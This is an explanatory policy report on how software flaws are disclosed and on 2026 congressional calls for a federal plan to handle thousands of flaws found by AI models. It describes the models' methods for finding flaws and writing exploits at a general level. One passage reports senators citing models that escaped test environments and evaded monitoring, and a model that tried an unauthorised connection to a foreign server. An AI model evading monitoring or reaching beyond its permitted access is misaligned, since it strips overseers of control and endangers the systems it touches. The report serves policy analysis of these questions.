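# Congressional calls for a federal process to disclose software vulnerabilities found by AI

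## How software flaws are disclosed, and what AI changed

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the program's owner did not permit, such as read another person's files or take over a machine. Over several decades, security researchers, software makers and a few public bodies have settled on a routine for handling these flaws, usually called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. This routine developed when finding a serious flaw took an expert a good deal of time. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic said that one of its models had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks. In May, 35 members of the US House of Representatives sent the White House a letter asking it to plan for reports in such numbers (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026).

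### The life of a flaw

In a hypothetical case, hundreds of products, from phone apps to hospital software, contain a copy of a small open-source library that opens compressed files. Two volunteers, called maintainers, look after the library. It sets aside a fixed amount of memory for each file's name but doesn't check that the name fits. A name that is too long overwrites neighboring memory, and a careful attacker can craft one that makes the program run the attacker's own instructions.

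*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, divides what happens next into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. In our case, a researcher (the "finder") discovers the flaw by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random files and watching for crashes. At this point the flaw is a zero-day, meaning the maintainers do not know of it and no fix exists. An exploit is code that makes use of a flaw. The finder writes a harmless one, a file that crashes the library, as a proof of concept.

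The finder then reports the flaw privately to the maintainers, or to the vendor if the product is commercial. This step can go wrong in many ways, and sometimes the finder has no address to write to. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, has tried to standardize it. CISA wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts. The paper advises suppliers to publish a policy on where to send reports, what testing they allow and what a report should contain, and to answer within a set time, such as two or three business days. The flaw is under embargo from the report until publication, which means that only people who need to know about it should be told.

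If the volunteers do not answer, or if hundreds of products need the same repair on the same day, the finder can bring in a coordinator, a third party that tracks down the right people and keeps them to one timetable. CERT/CC has done this work since 1988, according to its *CVD Guide*. CISA does it too, and takes reports through VINCE, a web platform hosted by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, staff check new reports for duplicates, study the problem with the vendor, and help to get a fix made. When possible, they give users time to apply the fix before the flaw is made public. CISA, the vendor and the finder then aim to publish simultaneously. If the vendor will not respond or will not set a reasonable timetable, CISA may publish as early as 45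 days after its first attempt at contact, with or without a patch.

The library's volunteers run the finder's file, see the crash, and decide how urgent the flaw is, a step called triage. They put it at the top of their list because a library that opens files from strangers is an easy target. The repair may be a single line that checks the length of the name. Testing that the line breaks nothing else takes longer, and the finder tries the new version to confirm that it fixes the flaw.

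When the maintainers release the patch, they also publish an advisory that lists the affected versions, the severity of the flaw, and what users should do. They could instead include the repair in a routine update without mentioning it, which security people call a silent fix. CISA advises against this, citing CERT/CC's judgment that users are far less likely to install a fix that nobody has described.

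The advisory carries an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. CVE Program's *About CVE* describes the list as a catalog with one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* dates the list to 1999; the MITRE Corporation maintains it, and CISA and its parent department sponsor it. By the list's 25th anniversary, over 400 partner organizations in 40 countries could also assign identifiers. A partner can reserve a number during the embargo and fill in the record later, and a vendor that doubts the flaw can have the record marked as disputed.

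A published record normally reaches the National Vulnerability Database within an hour. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs this database, and its analysts add a severity score, the type of error, and a machine-readable list of affected products if the record lacks them. A hospital's inventory software can use that list to identify a scheduling program that contains the faulty library. NIST now focuses this work on flaws that attackers are known to have used, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in a defined class of critical software.

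In the last phase, deployers, the people who run the software, install the patch. The phone app updates itself overnight. The hospital waits for a quiet weekend so it can test the new version first, and a forgotten device in a basement never gets the patch. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of the library to see which check was missing. If they exploit the flaw, CISA can add it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, which the agency set up in 2021 (SecurityWeek, *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*). Federal civilian agencies must act on the catalog, but private companies may treat it as advice. Under the directive that CISA (2026) issued in June, how quickly agencies must patch depends on whether the flaw is in the catalog, whether the machine faces the public internet, whether an attacker can fully automate the attack, and how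 much control a successful attack would bring (ExecutiveGov). The shortest deadline is now three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*.

### Why the finder waits, and for how long

This order of events is a compromise between two camps. One camp wanted full disclosure, which meant publishing every flaw immediately, if necessary on open mailing lists such as Full Disclosure. Its members argued that vendors ignored private reports, that users had a right to know, and that criminals might already have the flaw. Vendors tended to prefer secrecy, arguing that publishing a flaw before it has a patch helps attackers.

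Publishing a flaw and keeping it secret both carry risks. CERT/CC accepts that publication can favor attackers when the people running the software have no remedy. CISA acknowledges that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, because someone else may find the same flaw, and that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. A private report with a deadline gives the vendor a limited period of secrecy. Without the deadline, a vendor could keep the finder silent indefinitely. The usual deadline in the industry is 90 days, according to The Decoder.

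In the United States, private finders disclose software flaws mostly according to custom. The law that CISA cites for its program authorizes the agency to receive reports and set policies for coordinating them, but it does not oblige anyone to send one. The existing obligations fall on those who receive reports. A CISA directive requires federal civilian agencies to publish disclosure policies, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires the same of suppliers that operate there, while American suppliers at home face only a recommendation. The law is more likely to threaten finders than to require anything of them, since the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act can both apply to people who probe other people's software. CISA therefore asks suppliers to include a "safe harbor" in their policies, a promise not to take legal action against researchers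 who act in good faith. CISA acknowledges that some companies and agencies still react to unexpected reports with fear. The same customs apply to a company whose AI model has found thousands of flaws.

### What Anthropic announced in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available because it was too good at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing so that the model would be used for defense first. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It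 also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account, describes a simple search method. Researchers put a program and its source code in an environment cut off from the internet and ask the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where an error might be, runs the program to test the guess, and either reports that it found nothing or writes up the flaw with a proof of concept. Many copies work in parallel on different files, and a final copy rereads each report and discards the trivial ones. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the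 model one evening for a way into a system and had a working exploit by morning.

Anthropic published only a few examples, nearly all of them flaws that already had patches:

- In OpenBSD, which has a reputation for security, the model found a 27-year-old error in the code that tracks which parts of a network message have arrived. A malformed acknowledgment crashes the machine from a distance.
- In FFmpeg, a video library inside countless other products, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Carlini and colleagues do not rate this one as critical, and they doubt that anyone could easily build a working attack on it.
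- The FreeBSD flaw, 17 years old and now listed as CVE-2026-4747, is much worse. It is a relative of the one in our invented library: a file-sharing service accepts up to 400 bytes of data into a space with room for 96. Anyone on the internet could take complete control of a server running the service. The model found the flaw and wrote the exploit with no human help after the initial request.
- In the Linux kernel it combined two, three or four flaws to turn an ordinary user account into full control of the machine. It also found flaws that an outsider could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them.

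Carlini and colleagues also compared Mythos Preview with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, which confines a hijacked page, so none of these exploits would have been enough to take over a user's computer.

Outsiders have good reason to believe the published examples. Each concerns a named program that anyone can inspect, and Anthropic reported that the maintainers had patched the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws. The FreeBSD example has something closer to an independent check, since Carlini and colleagues mention an outside research company that got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw with human guidance.

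The claim of "thousands" rests on Anthropic's own count. For memory errors the count may well be sound, because a standard tool flags every illegal memory access, which makes false reports easy to catch. No such tool exists for logic errors, such as a login page that lets people in without a password. Anthropic therefore pays contractors to check each report by hand before it goes to a maintainer. In 198 reports, the contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time and were within one level 98% of the time. Carlini and colleagues extrapolate from these to more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. I put limited weight on this extrapolation because Anthropic sends its most severe findings to the contractors first, so the 198 are unlikely to be typical of the rest. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from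 the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that Anthropic had not said how many of the findings anyone had validated.

For flaws that still lack a patch, Anthropic published hashes, which are short strings computed from documents. When the company later releases a document, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the document existed in April. Until then, a hash proves very little, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the files could be empty. They promise to release each file within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker.

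Outside testers have supported the broader claim about the model's skill. The security firm XBOW found it a "significant step up over all existing models" on a test of web exploits, and the model ranked first on two academic benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. These results were relayed by Anthropic, and they measure how well the model writes exploits, so they do not show how many real flaws it has found. About a month after the launch, the company and some 50 partners said they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, The Decoder reported.

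The most widely repeated figure, cited in both the House letter and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, was that over 99% of the findings had no patch on 7 April. That is a share of all the *potential* vulnerabilities the model had found, and Carlini and colleagues attribute it to the length of their own checking process. Many maintainers had presumably not yet heard from the company, so the figure is weak evidence that they were slow to write patches. At that date, the shortage of people to check reports may have mattered as much as the shortage of people to write patches.

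### Finding, fixing and exploiting

Whether discoveries on this scale make software safer depends on how fast people and models find flaws, how fast software makers and users fix them, and how fast attackers can exploit them.

The number of open flaws grows each month by the number reported minus the number fixed. Suppose a model reports 30 flaws a month in the invented library and its two volunteers can fix five. After four months, 100 flaws are open, and anyone with a comparable model could find them too. AI can also speed up fixing by drafting patches and sorting reports, but someone still has to test and release each patch.

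Carlini and colleagues tested how quickly an attacker could exploit flaws that already had patches. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to write a working exploit succeeded. The company describes two of these exploits in detail. One took half a day and cost under $1,000, and the other took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Such work has historically taken a skilled researcher days to weeks. These two exploits are not typical of what an attacker would face, because the company chose them as its best demonstrations and both need an unusual permission that well-protected machines switch off.

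When attackers build exploits faster, users are exposed for longer even if they patch as quickly as before. If the hospital installs a patch after 14 days and attackers need ten days to build an exploit from it, the hospital is exposed for four days. If attackers need half a day, it is exposed for thirteen and a half. In that case, a federal agency that meets the three-day deadline would still be exposed for two and a half days. Carlini and colleagues expect a difficult period at first, but they expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run, as they did with fuzzing, once developers use such models to catch flaws before the code ships.

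## What members of Congress have asked for

Reps. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, led the House letter to the White House, which 33 colleagues also signed. They sent it on 13 May 2026, five weeks after Anthropic's announcement. It is the most detailed of several requests that members of Congress made in 2026 about AI and software flaws. Others came from a House hearing in June and from two senators in the autumn. By November the subject had shifted from disclosure to cyber defense in general.

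### The letter of 13 May

Nineteen Republicans and 16 Democrats signed the letter to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose White House office (ONCD) coordinates federal cyber policy. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the first report of the letter, counted 32 signers, but the text that Rep. Latta's office published lists 35, as does MeriTalk's *Lawmakers plead for AI vulnerability disclosure plan*.

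The signers want ONCD to bring agencies and companies together to plan for large numbers of vulnerability reports, and to widen access to the new models for trusted defenders, under controls. They also want it to recommend whether and how the government should help check, rank and patch flaws in both commercial and government software.

The members' main example is Mythos Preview, and they repeat Anthropic's figure that 99% of the vulnerabilities found were unpatched. They also cite press reports that the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organizations access to the model, and that unauthorized users had reached it through an outside vendor's systems. Representative Latta's office issued a press release, *Latta, Matsui, and 33 Members Send Letter to National Cyber Director*, in which Latta stressed that China would look for similar tools and Matsui spoke of the hospitals,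 banks, utilities and schools that depend on quick patching.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes guidance on fixing flaws in AI systems, and CISA had already published a playbook for sharing information about AI security. The signers argue that such efforts should also cover ordinary software flaws found by AI models, and that these flaws will probably need traditional cyber defense as well. For example, the volunteers who maintain a file library have to fix a missing length check whether a person or an AI model finds it.

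The letter contains seven requests:

1. Plan for large numbers of reports. ONCD would set out how agencies, vendors, maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure should receive AI-found flaws, verify them, remove duplicates and rank them, and how to protect exploit code while vendors prepare fixes. It would also cover what to tell customers when no patch exists or nobody can install it quickly.
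2. Identify the software on which much else depends. ONCD would review existing efforts to find the most common and critical libraries and fill any gaps. The criteria could be public, but only vetted people would see the sensitive details, since a published list could serve attackers as a map of targets.
3. Find and fix flaws before adversaries do. The government would encourage AI developers to offer maintainers and security groups early access, free or at a discount, and would help critical infrastructure operators install patches and check that they work. It would also consider paying for research on automated checking and repair.
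4. Write rules for dangerous findings. ONCD and other agencies would decide what anyone may publish, what only affected vendors or vetted defenders should see, and what belongs in restricted government channels. The rules would cover exploit code and also research that could help someone make biological or other weapons.
5. Set up a voluntary framework for early access to models. It would define who qualifies, how developers vet them, what they may do with a model, what they must disclose, and how they lose access if they misuse it.
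6. Watch for sudden jumps in AI capability. Agencies would identify when a model crosses a threshold in hacking, weapons-related science or AI research, and would brief Congress. ONCD would also plan for emergencies such as the theft of a model.
7. Tell Congress which laws stand in the way. The signers mention antitrust, liability and confidentiality, and possible changes to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects firms that share cyber threat information. They also ask whether agencies have enough authority when an attack is imminent and "involuntary patching" may be necessary.

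ONCD would bring the agencies together for this work, but CISA, acting for the Department of Homeland Security, would lead in coordinating how vulnerabilities are handled and planning repairs. NIST and its AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would help evaluate models and develop technical standards and rules for access. The Office of Management and Budget would help federal agencies carry out the plan. ONCD would consult the Treasury on financial and national security questions, and the National Economic Council on competitiveness.

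This arrangement leaves disclosure with CISA, which already coordinates it. One weakness in May 2026 was that CISA reportedly lacked full access to Mythos Preview while the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence, had it, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*. The signers cite an earlier report of the same problem and ask ONCD to make sure CISA gets access.

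The letter is not legally binding, and neither chamber voted on it. Its only deadlines were for Cairncross to brief congressional staff within 30 days, by 12 June, and to reply in writing within 45 days, by 27 June. In the reply, he was to describe the administration's current plan, name the responsible agencies, say when the first meeting with industry would take place, and list any laws that Congress should consider changing.

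In practice, the letter is a list of questions that a disclosure policy would have to answer. The signers do not say how many days a vendor should have to fix a flaw, or when a finder may publish. They also leave open the larger question of what role, "if any," the government should play in securing systems outside it. They tell ONCD to avoid duplicating work that is already effective.

### No public answer from ONCD

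ONCD does not appear to have published a reply, and no one appears to have publicly announced that the briefing took place. This is weak evidence that ONCD did not respond, since officials can brief congressional staff in private and send letters that are never released.

The administration acted before either deadline. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which calls for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The clearinghouse opened in July under the name Gold Eagle. It overlaps with the first of the seven requests, but the letter should not be credited for it, because Axios reported on the day of the letter that the White House was already considering executive action on AI and cybersecurity, and that disagreements over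 how strict to be had delayed it.

### The demonstration and the June hearing

In the same week, probably on the same day, Anthropic executives gave members of the House Homeland Security Committee a live demonstration of how Mythos Preview finds software flaws and reasons about them. Two people described the session to Government Executive on condition of anonymity. One, a committee aide, said it had reinforced the urgency of getting the best American models to federal agencies, "including our civilian cyber defenders." The other said members had asked about water systems and local governments with little money for security, and about Anthropic's legal dispute with the Defense Department, which had designated the company a supply chain risk. Neither described any discussion of how those who find flaws should disclose them.

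On 4 June, two days after the executive order, the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee held a public hearing. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) contains a transcript. Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chaired the hearing, said he would watch how CISA turned early access to models into practical guidance and repairs for critical infrastructure. The four witnesses disagreed about what the real problem was.

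In *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (2026), Joyce, a vice president at Google Threat Intelligence, described a case in which disclosure worked. Criminals had used an AI model to help find a zero-day and build an exploit for it, which they planned to use against many targets at once. Google told the vendor, and the two had the flaw patched before any mass attack could begin. It was the only confirmed case of its kind that Google had seen, though Joyce assumed that other AI-built exploits were already in use. She mentioned no federal coordinator, which suggests that the existing process can handle a single flaw when the vendor is willing, but the case doesn't show how the process would handle thousands. Joyce warned of a "deluge" and said that a security team handed thousands of unranked flaws would soon suffer from patch fatigue. She recommended automated defense, which Google sells, and at the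 hearing she also suggested grants for critical infrastructure operators.

Jack Cable, a former CISA adviser who now runs the security company Corridor, said that Anthropic had disclosed over 1,500 of its model's findings, and that by 22 May the people responsible for the software had fixed 6% of them, or about 90. The 6% figure is better evidence of slow repair than the 99% figure because it leaves out flaws that nobody had yet reported. But the count came only 45 days after Anthropic's announcement, so many of the reports were probably well short of the industry's usual 90-day deadline.

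Cable concluded that "we will not be able to patch our way out of these issues." He wanted developers to prevent whole classes of flaws, especially by rewriting old code in "memory-safe" languages, which block errors such as the overlong file name in our invented library. He asked Congress to give a nonprofit several billion dollars to do this for critical open-source software. Preventing flaws is also Corridor's business. Even if he is right that AI has cut the time for such rewriting from years to weeks, someone still has to deal with the reports that have already arrived.

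In his written testimony, Cable was less sure how many more reports to expect. Mozilla had fixed 271 Firefox flaws that it credited Mythos Preview with finding, after an earlier Anthropic model had found 22. The developers of curl, a widely used open-source library, reported only one new flaw found by Mythos Preview. A federal plan would therefore have to serve projects that receive hundreds of reports as well as those that receive hardly any.

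Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI support. He urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, arguing that trusted relationships work faster than new institutions. Many AI developers already share information voluntarily with the government, including CAISI, and the forum's members share it with each other. He asked for clear guidance on what competitors may tell one another under antitrust law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies give to agencies. He also wanted these channels to favor useful information over volume.

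Meserole's advice fits the signers' wish to avoid duplication, but it does little for the two volunteers in our example, who don't belong to a forum of AI companies. He also disputed that Mythos Preview was a sudden jump. He said its abilities were in line with forecasts from over a year earlier and that policymakers should have expected them.

Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spoke most directly about disclosure and focused his criticism on the government. Agencies such as the NSA also look for flaws, and they sometimes keep them secret to use for spying. His written testimony gives the example of EternalBlue, an exploit that the NSA developed and that hostile states and criminals later used. He argued that AI weakens the case for such secrecy. As flaws become easier to find, someone else is more likely to discover the ones an agency is hiding,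 which makes fixing them promptly more valuable relative to keeping them secret. He wanted the government to commit fully to disclosing flaws and helping to fix them. He told the subcommittee that the new executive order did nothing to prevent agencies from using their early access to AI models to hoard more flaws.

The argument is sound but incomplete. Guariglia gave examples of two parties finding the same flaw but did not say how often this happens, which is an empirical question.

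Vince Fong, a California Republican on the subcommittee who had signed the May letter, asked what would happen to a rural hospital or water district that saw the same list of flaws as a large company but could not keep up. Cable answered that software makers should do more so that such customers have less to patch.

Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, objected that the executive order only invites AI developers to let the government examine new models before release. Large banks had told him they used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws. He said the country had been lucky that Anthropic gave defenders a head start, and was "crossing [its] fingers" that the next company would do the same. Cable defended the voluntary approach. He thought wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and pointed out that models anyone can download were only months behind.

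Magaziner then asked which agency should examine new models. He said that the order gave the main role to the Treasury, that draft legislation would give it to the Commerce Department, and that a colleague had said Congress created CISA for this kind of work. Only Meserole responded, and he praised CAISI's expertise without saying which agency should be in charge.

### The Cantwell and Rounds letters

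Over the summer, senators wrote to Cairncross about narrower matters. According to the Office of Senator Budd (2026), Senator Ted Budd raised reports on 26 June that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing the results of its model tests. In August, a group of senators asked Cairncross and five other officials for a clear public framework on restricting AI models, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026).

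The broader calls of the autumn came from Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds of South Dakota, the Republican who chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. Their first letter, announced on 13 October, went to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who also chairs a White House task force on "super intelligence," and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

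The senators worried most about how AI systems behave. They wrote that companies and researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or done other unexpected things. They also noted that AI was getting much better at finding software flaws. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*, they wanted a national response built on "standards, testing, auditing, and defensive AI."

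Their priorities included faster work on safety standards at NIST and enough money and experts for NIST's AI center, which appears to be CAISI under a new name. They also wanted that center, the Department of Energy and the National Laboratories to be able to test advanced models independently, with help from qualified outside testers. Their four-part formula does not cover reporting software flaws.

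The second letter, dated 17 November, comes closer to the subject. In the text that the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published, Cantwell and Rounds urge Clayton's task force to start a national effort against AI-enabled cyber threats, and they give four recent developments as reasons:

- AI had uncovered serious, decades-old flaws in PHP, software that runs millions of websites.
- Major banks had found unauthorized AI agents in customers' accounts, and in some cases could not tell whether the customer had sent them.
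- A series of cyberattacks on companies and financial institutions in Japan had led to large data breaches.
- In a security test by the AI company Cohere, a Chinese-developed model had tried to connect to a server in China without permission. The senators acknowledge that this does not establish malicious intent.

Only the PHP example involves disclosing and repairing flaws found by AI. The others support a general argument for better defenses, but a disclosure process would do little to keep an unwelcome agent out of a bank account.

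The senators then set two priorities. The first is to protect existing systems with AI tools that look for flaws, write and test fixes, and block attacks until a permanent fix is in place. NIST would develop guidance and standards for these tools, and CISA would help spread them to banks, hospitals, utilities, small businesses and government agencies. The second is to secure the AI agents that do this work, since an agent with permission to repair software can also damage it or access systems it should not. NIST would write standards for these agents on test environments, access limits and continuous monitoring.

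To put both into practice, the senators propose a national "grand challenge" in which government, industry and researchers would use AI to find and fix flaws in widely used software. The idea comes partly from Operation Patchlight, a proposal by the think tank Institute for Progress that the House members had also cited in May. Participants would have to show that they can shorten the time between the discovery of a critical flaw and effective protection against it, and NIST would decide how to measure this. This requirement is the closest any of the letters comes to a test of success, although the senators name no target.

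*Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports that Clayton had not commented on the letter by 18 November. He had told Fox Business that recent outages at banks, technology companies and airlines happened because institutions were patching on a much larger scale than before and some systems did not come back as expected. If he is right, a plan that only shortens patching deadlines could cause more outages. The senators had also said that testing and installing patches across connected systems can take weeks or months and may disrupt essential services.

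### Where the calls agree and differ

The House members and the senators both want the government to bring together AI developers, software companies and infrastructure operators because they doubt that companies can handle the problem alone. They want defenders to have strong AI tools before attackers do. They also recognize that finding flaws is now the easier part of the work. Both groups want NIST to handle the technical standards and CISA to reach the organizations that run the software.

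Members of Congress disagree about who should be in charge. The House members chose ONCD to convene the work and CISA to lead on vulnerabilities. By autumn, the senators were writing to a task force under the Director of National Intelligence. Its chair can presumably get the attention of many agencies, but he also oversees the intelligence agencies, some of which have reasons to keep a flaw secret. The House members had recognized this conflict and asked whether the government's procedure for deciding which flaws to disclose needs to change. Cantwell and Rounds do not mention the conflict in their November letter, and that omission makes Guariglia's warning more pressing.

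The dispute over whether measures should be voluntary or required is mostly about testing AI models before release. The May letter builds on voluntary cooperation. Magaziner leaned toward requirements, and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, wanted companies to prove that their systems are safe. In the Senate, Josh Hawley welcomed the executive order but told Roll Call that he "would go farther" with a bill he wrote with Richard Blumenthal. Cantwell has said that federal agencies must take the lead in testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. The October priorities would give agencies more capacity to test, but that capacity would be of limited use if developers have no duty to submit their models.

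A duty to test models would not by itself require anyone to report the software flaws that a model finds. In the letters, the House members' plan for early access comes closest to creating a reporting duty. Defenders who receive a model under the plan would have disclosure obligations, though the framework as a whole would be voluntary.

The largest difference is the attention given to disclosure, which is the central subject in May. The word does not appear in the November letter, where the senators write about finding, fixing and blocking. They may have thought that Gold Eagle, by then four months old, already covered disclosure, but they do not mention Gold Eagle, and they say that a coordinated national strategy is still missing.

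None of the letters sets a deadline for fixing a flaw, names an official to decide when a vendor and an agency disagree about publishing, or proposes a budget. The billions Cable mentioned were for rewriting software, and he was a witness, not a member of Congress. Letters to the executive branch usually leave such details to the agencies, which have the staff to work them out. But the two volunteers with 30 new reports a month need to know who will remove the duplicates, who will pay for their time, and how long they have before someone publishes, and none of the letters includes this information.

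## Receiving, checking and ranking the reports

The first request in the May letter covers the period between a finder reporting a flaw and a maintainer starting to repair it. In that time, someone has to receive the report, compare it with others, check that the flaw is real, judge how urgent it is, and pass the report to everyone who ships the faulty code. Most of this work requires staff, and using a model to find flaws faster doesn't add any. The administration built its clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, for this work.

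### What each step needs, and where it fails

A coordinator can only act on a report that has enough detail to reproduce the flaw. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* asks for the product and version, a technical description with a proof of concept if possible, the conditions an attacker would need, and the tools the finder used. The finder can attach one file of up to 10 megabytes and describe several flaws on one form if they affect the same product. This suits a person who has spent a month on one program, but a company whose model has found flaws in 400 programs would have to fill in the form 400 times. Bulk reports therefore need a channel that software can use. The drawback is that such a channel would remove the tedium that probably discouraged some people from sending in guesses.

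Two reports of the same flaw may look nothing alike. For the invented file library, one finder might describe a crash in a phone app and another a missing length check in the source code. Only someone who traces the crash to the missing check will see that the reports match. If the coordinator misses the match, the two volunteers do the same work twice. Wrongly merging reports of two different flaws is worse, because one flaw then stays unpatched.

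Duplicates become more common when several finders search the same code. In mid-October 2026, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), OpenAI ran an unreleased model over the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. The model was looking for privilege escalation flaws, which turn an ordinary user account into full control of a machine. During the ten-day scan, other contributors patched more than 100 such flaws in the kernel, and about 300 more were under public discussion. A coordinator with only OpenAI's findings could not have known how many of them someone else had already reported.

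In the same scan, OpenAI's pipeline flagged 2,300 candidate flaws, reproduced 1,700 of them, and built 948 working exploits against a standard desktop version of Linux. It did not reproduce the other 600, about a quarter of the candidates. Some of these may be real flaws that the pipeline failed to trigger, so this share is not a false-alarm rate. All the counts are OpenAI's own. The scan cost about $1.2 million in API credits, or some $520 per candidate. A finder who forwards the raw list without testing it passes much of that cost on to the maintainers.

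After verification, someone has to judge how much harm the flaw could do and how soon people need to fix it. CVE-2026-98432, a kernel flaw reported by an Anthropic researcher, shows why these judgments are separate. An attacker can trigger it over the network without logging in, and it scores 9.8 out of 10 on the usual severity scale. The exploit that Anthropic described works on servers that accept multipath TCP, a method of spreading one connection over several networks. Such servers are more common than a reader of the code might guess. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins pointed out that Debian, a major Linux distribution, switches the feature on by default, and that programs written in recent versions of the Go language use it whenever they can. His scans found about 2.1 million reachable servers. Even so, Hackaday had seen no mass exploitation by early November and thought the flaw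 might be harder to trigger than one would expect from its score.

To rank this flaw correctly, a coordinator would have needed the score, data on how people configure their servers, and news of what attackers were doing. Crystal Morin of the security firm Sysdig similarly said in ITPro's *‘The economics of vulnerability discovery have changed’* that a fixed score roughly indicates how bad a flaw could be in theory, but not whether anyone can exploit it in a particular organization's systems. CERT/CC offers a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which helps each organization decide how to respond according to its own risk. The government can add information that private coordinators usually lack, such as which systems foreign spies want to enter and which industries criminal gangs are currently attacking, as Cybersecurity Dive noted in August.

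The last step is to pass the report on, often to more people than the finder expects. The Linux kernel's developers released a four-line fix for CVE-2026-98432 in mid-October, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, which package Linux for their own users, still listed their products as vulnerable. CERT/CC's *Case Handling* explains that on VINCE, the platform CISA used for its disclosure cases until this autumn, a vendor receives an email when a coordinator adds it to a case. The coordinator has to know that the vendor uses the code, and often nobody has written this down. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* mentions the 2021 flaw in Log4j, an open-source logging tool, which took CISA and private companies months to find and fix in all the software that contained it.

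### How many reports there are

The CVE list held about 327,000 records by April 2026 and is growing quickly. Jerry Gamblin, an engineer at Cisco, counted 48,171 records published in 2025, or 132 a day, and 18,247 more by mid-April 2026, or 174 a day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. A forum of incident response teams had predicted 50,000 for all of 2026, and Gamblin predicted 70,135. By mid-September, the year's total had passed 67,000 and a new forecast put it at 96,000, according to ITPro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*. If the two counts are comparable, the list gained about 315 records a day between mid-April and mid-September, and more in those five months than in all of 2025.

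ITPro attributes the growth to AI-assisted research. The timing fits, but the count was already up 27.9% on the previous year a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, too soon for that model to have had much effect. The number of organizations that can assign identifiers had also risen, to 502 by the end of March, which can increase the number of records even if the number of flaws stays the same. The list also undercounts the flaws that models have found, because a flaw under embargo has no public record yet.

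The organizations that keep these records have had to change what they do. In April 2026, NIST decided to analyze only some CVE records. For the hospital with the invented library, the record for the flaw could therefore arrive without a machine-readable list of affected products, and the inventory software could find no match. In August, NIST asked the public how to modernize the National Vulnerability Database. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by proposing structural changes to the whole CVE system. CISA published a plan, without deadlines, to move the CVE program from a "growth era" to a "quality era," with more complete and timely records. Cian Heasley of the consultancy Acumen Cyber told ITPro that a cleaner feed of records won't reduce anyone's patching backlog.

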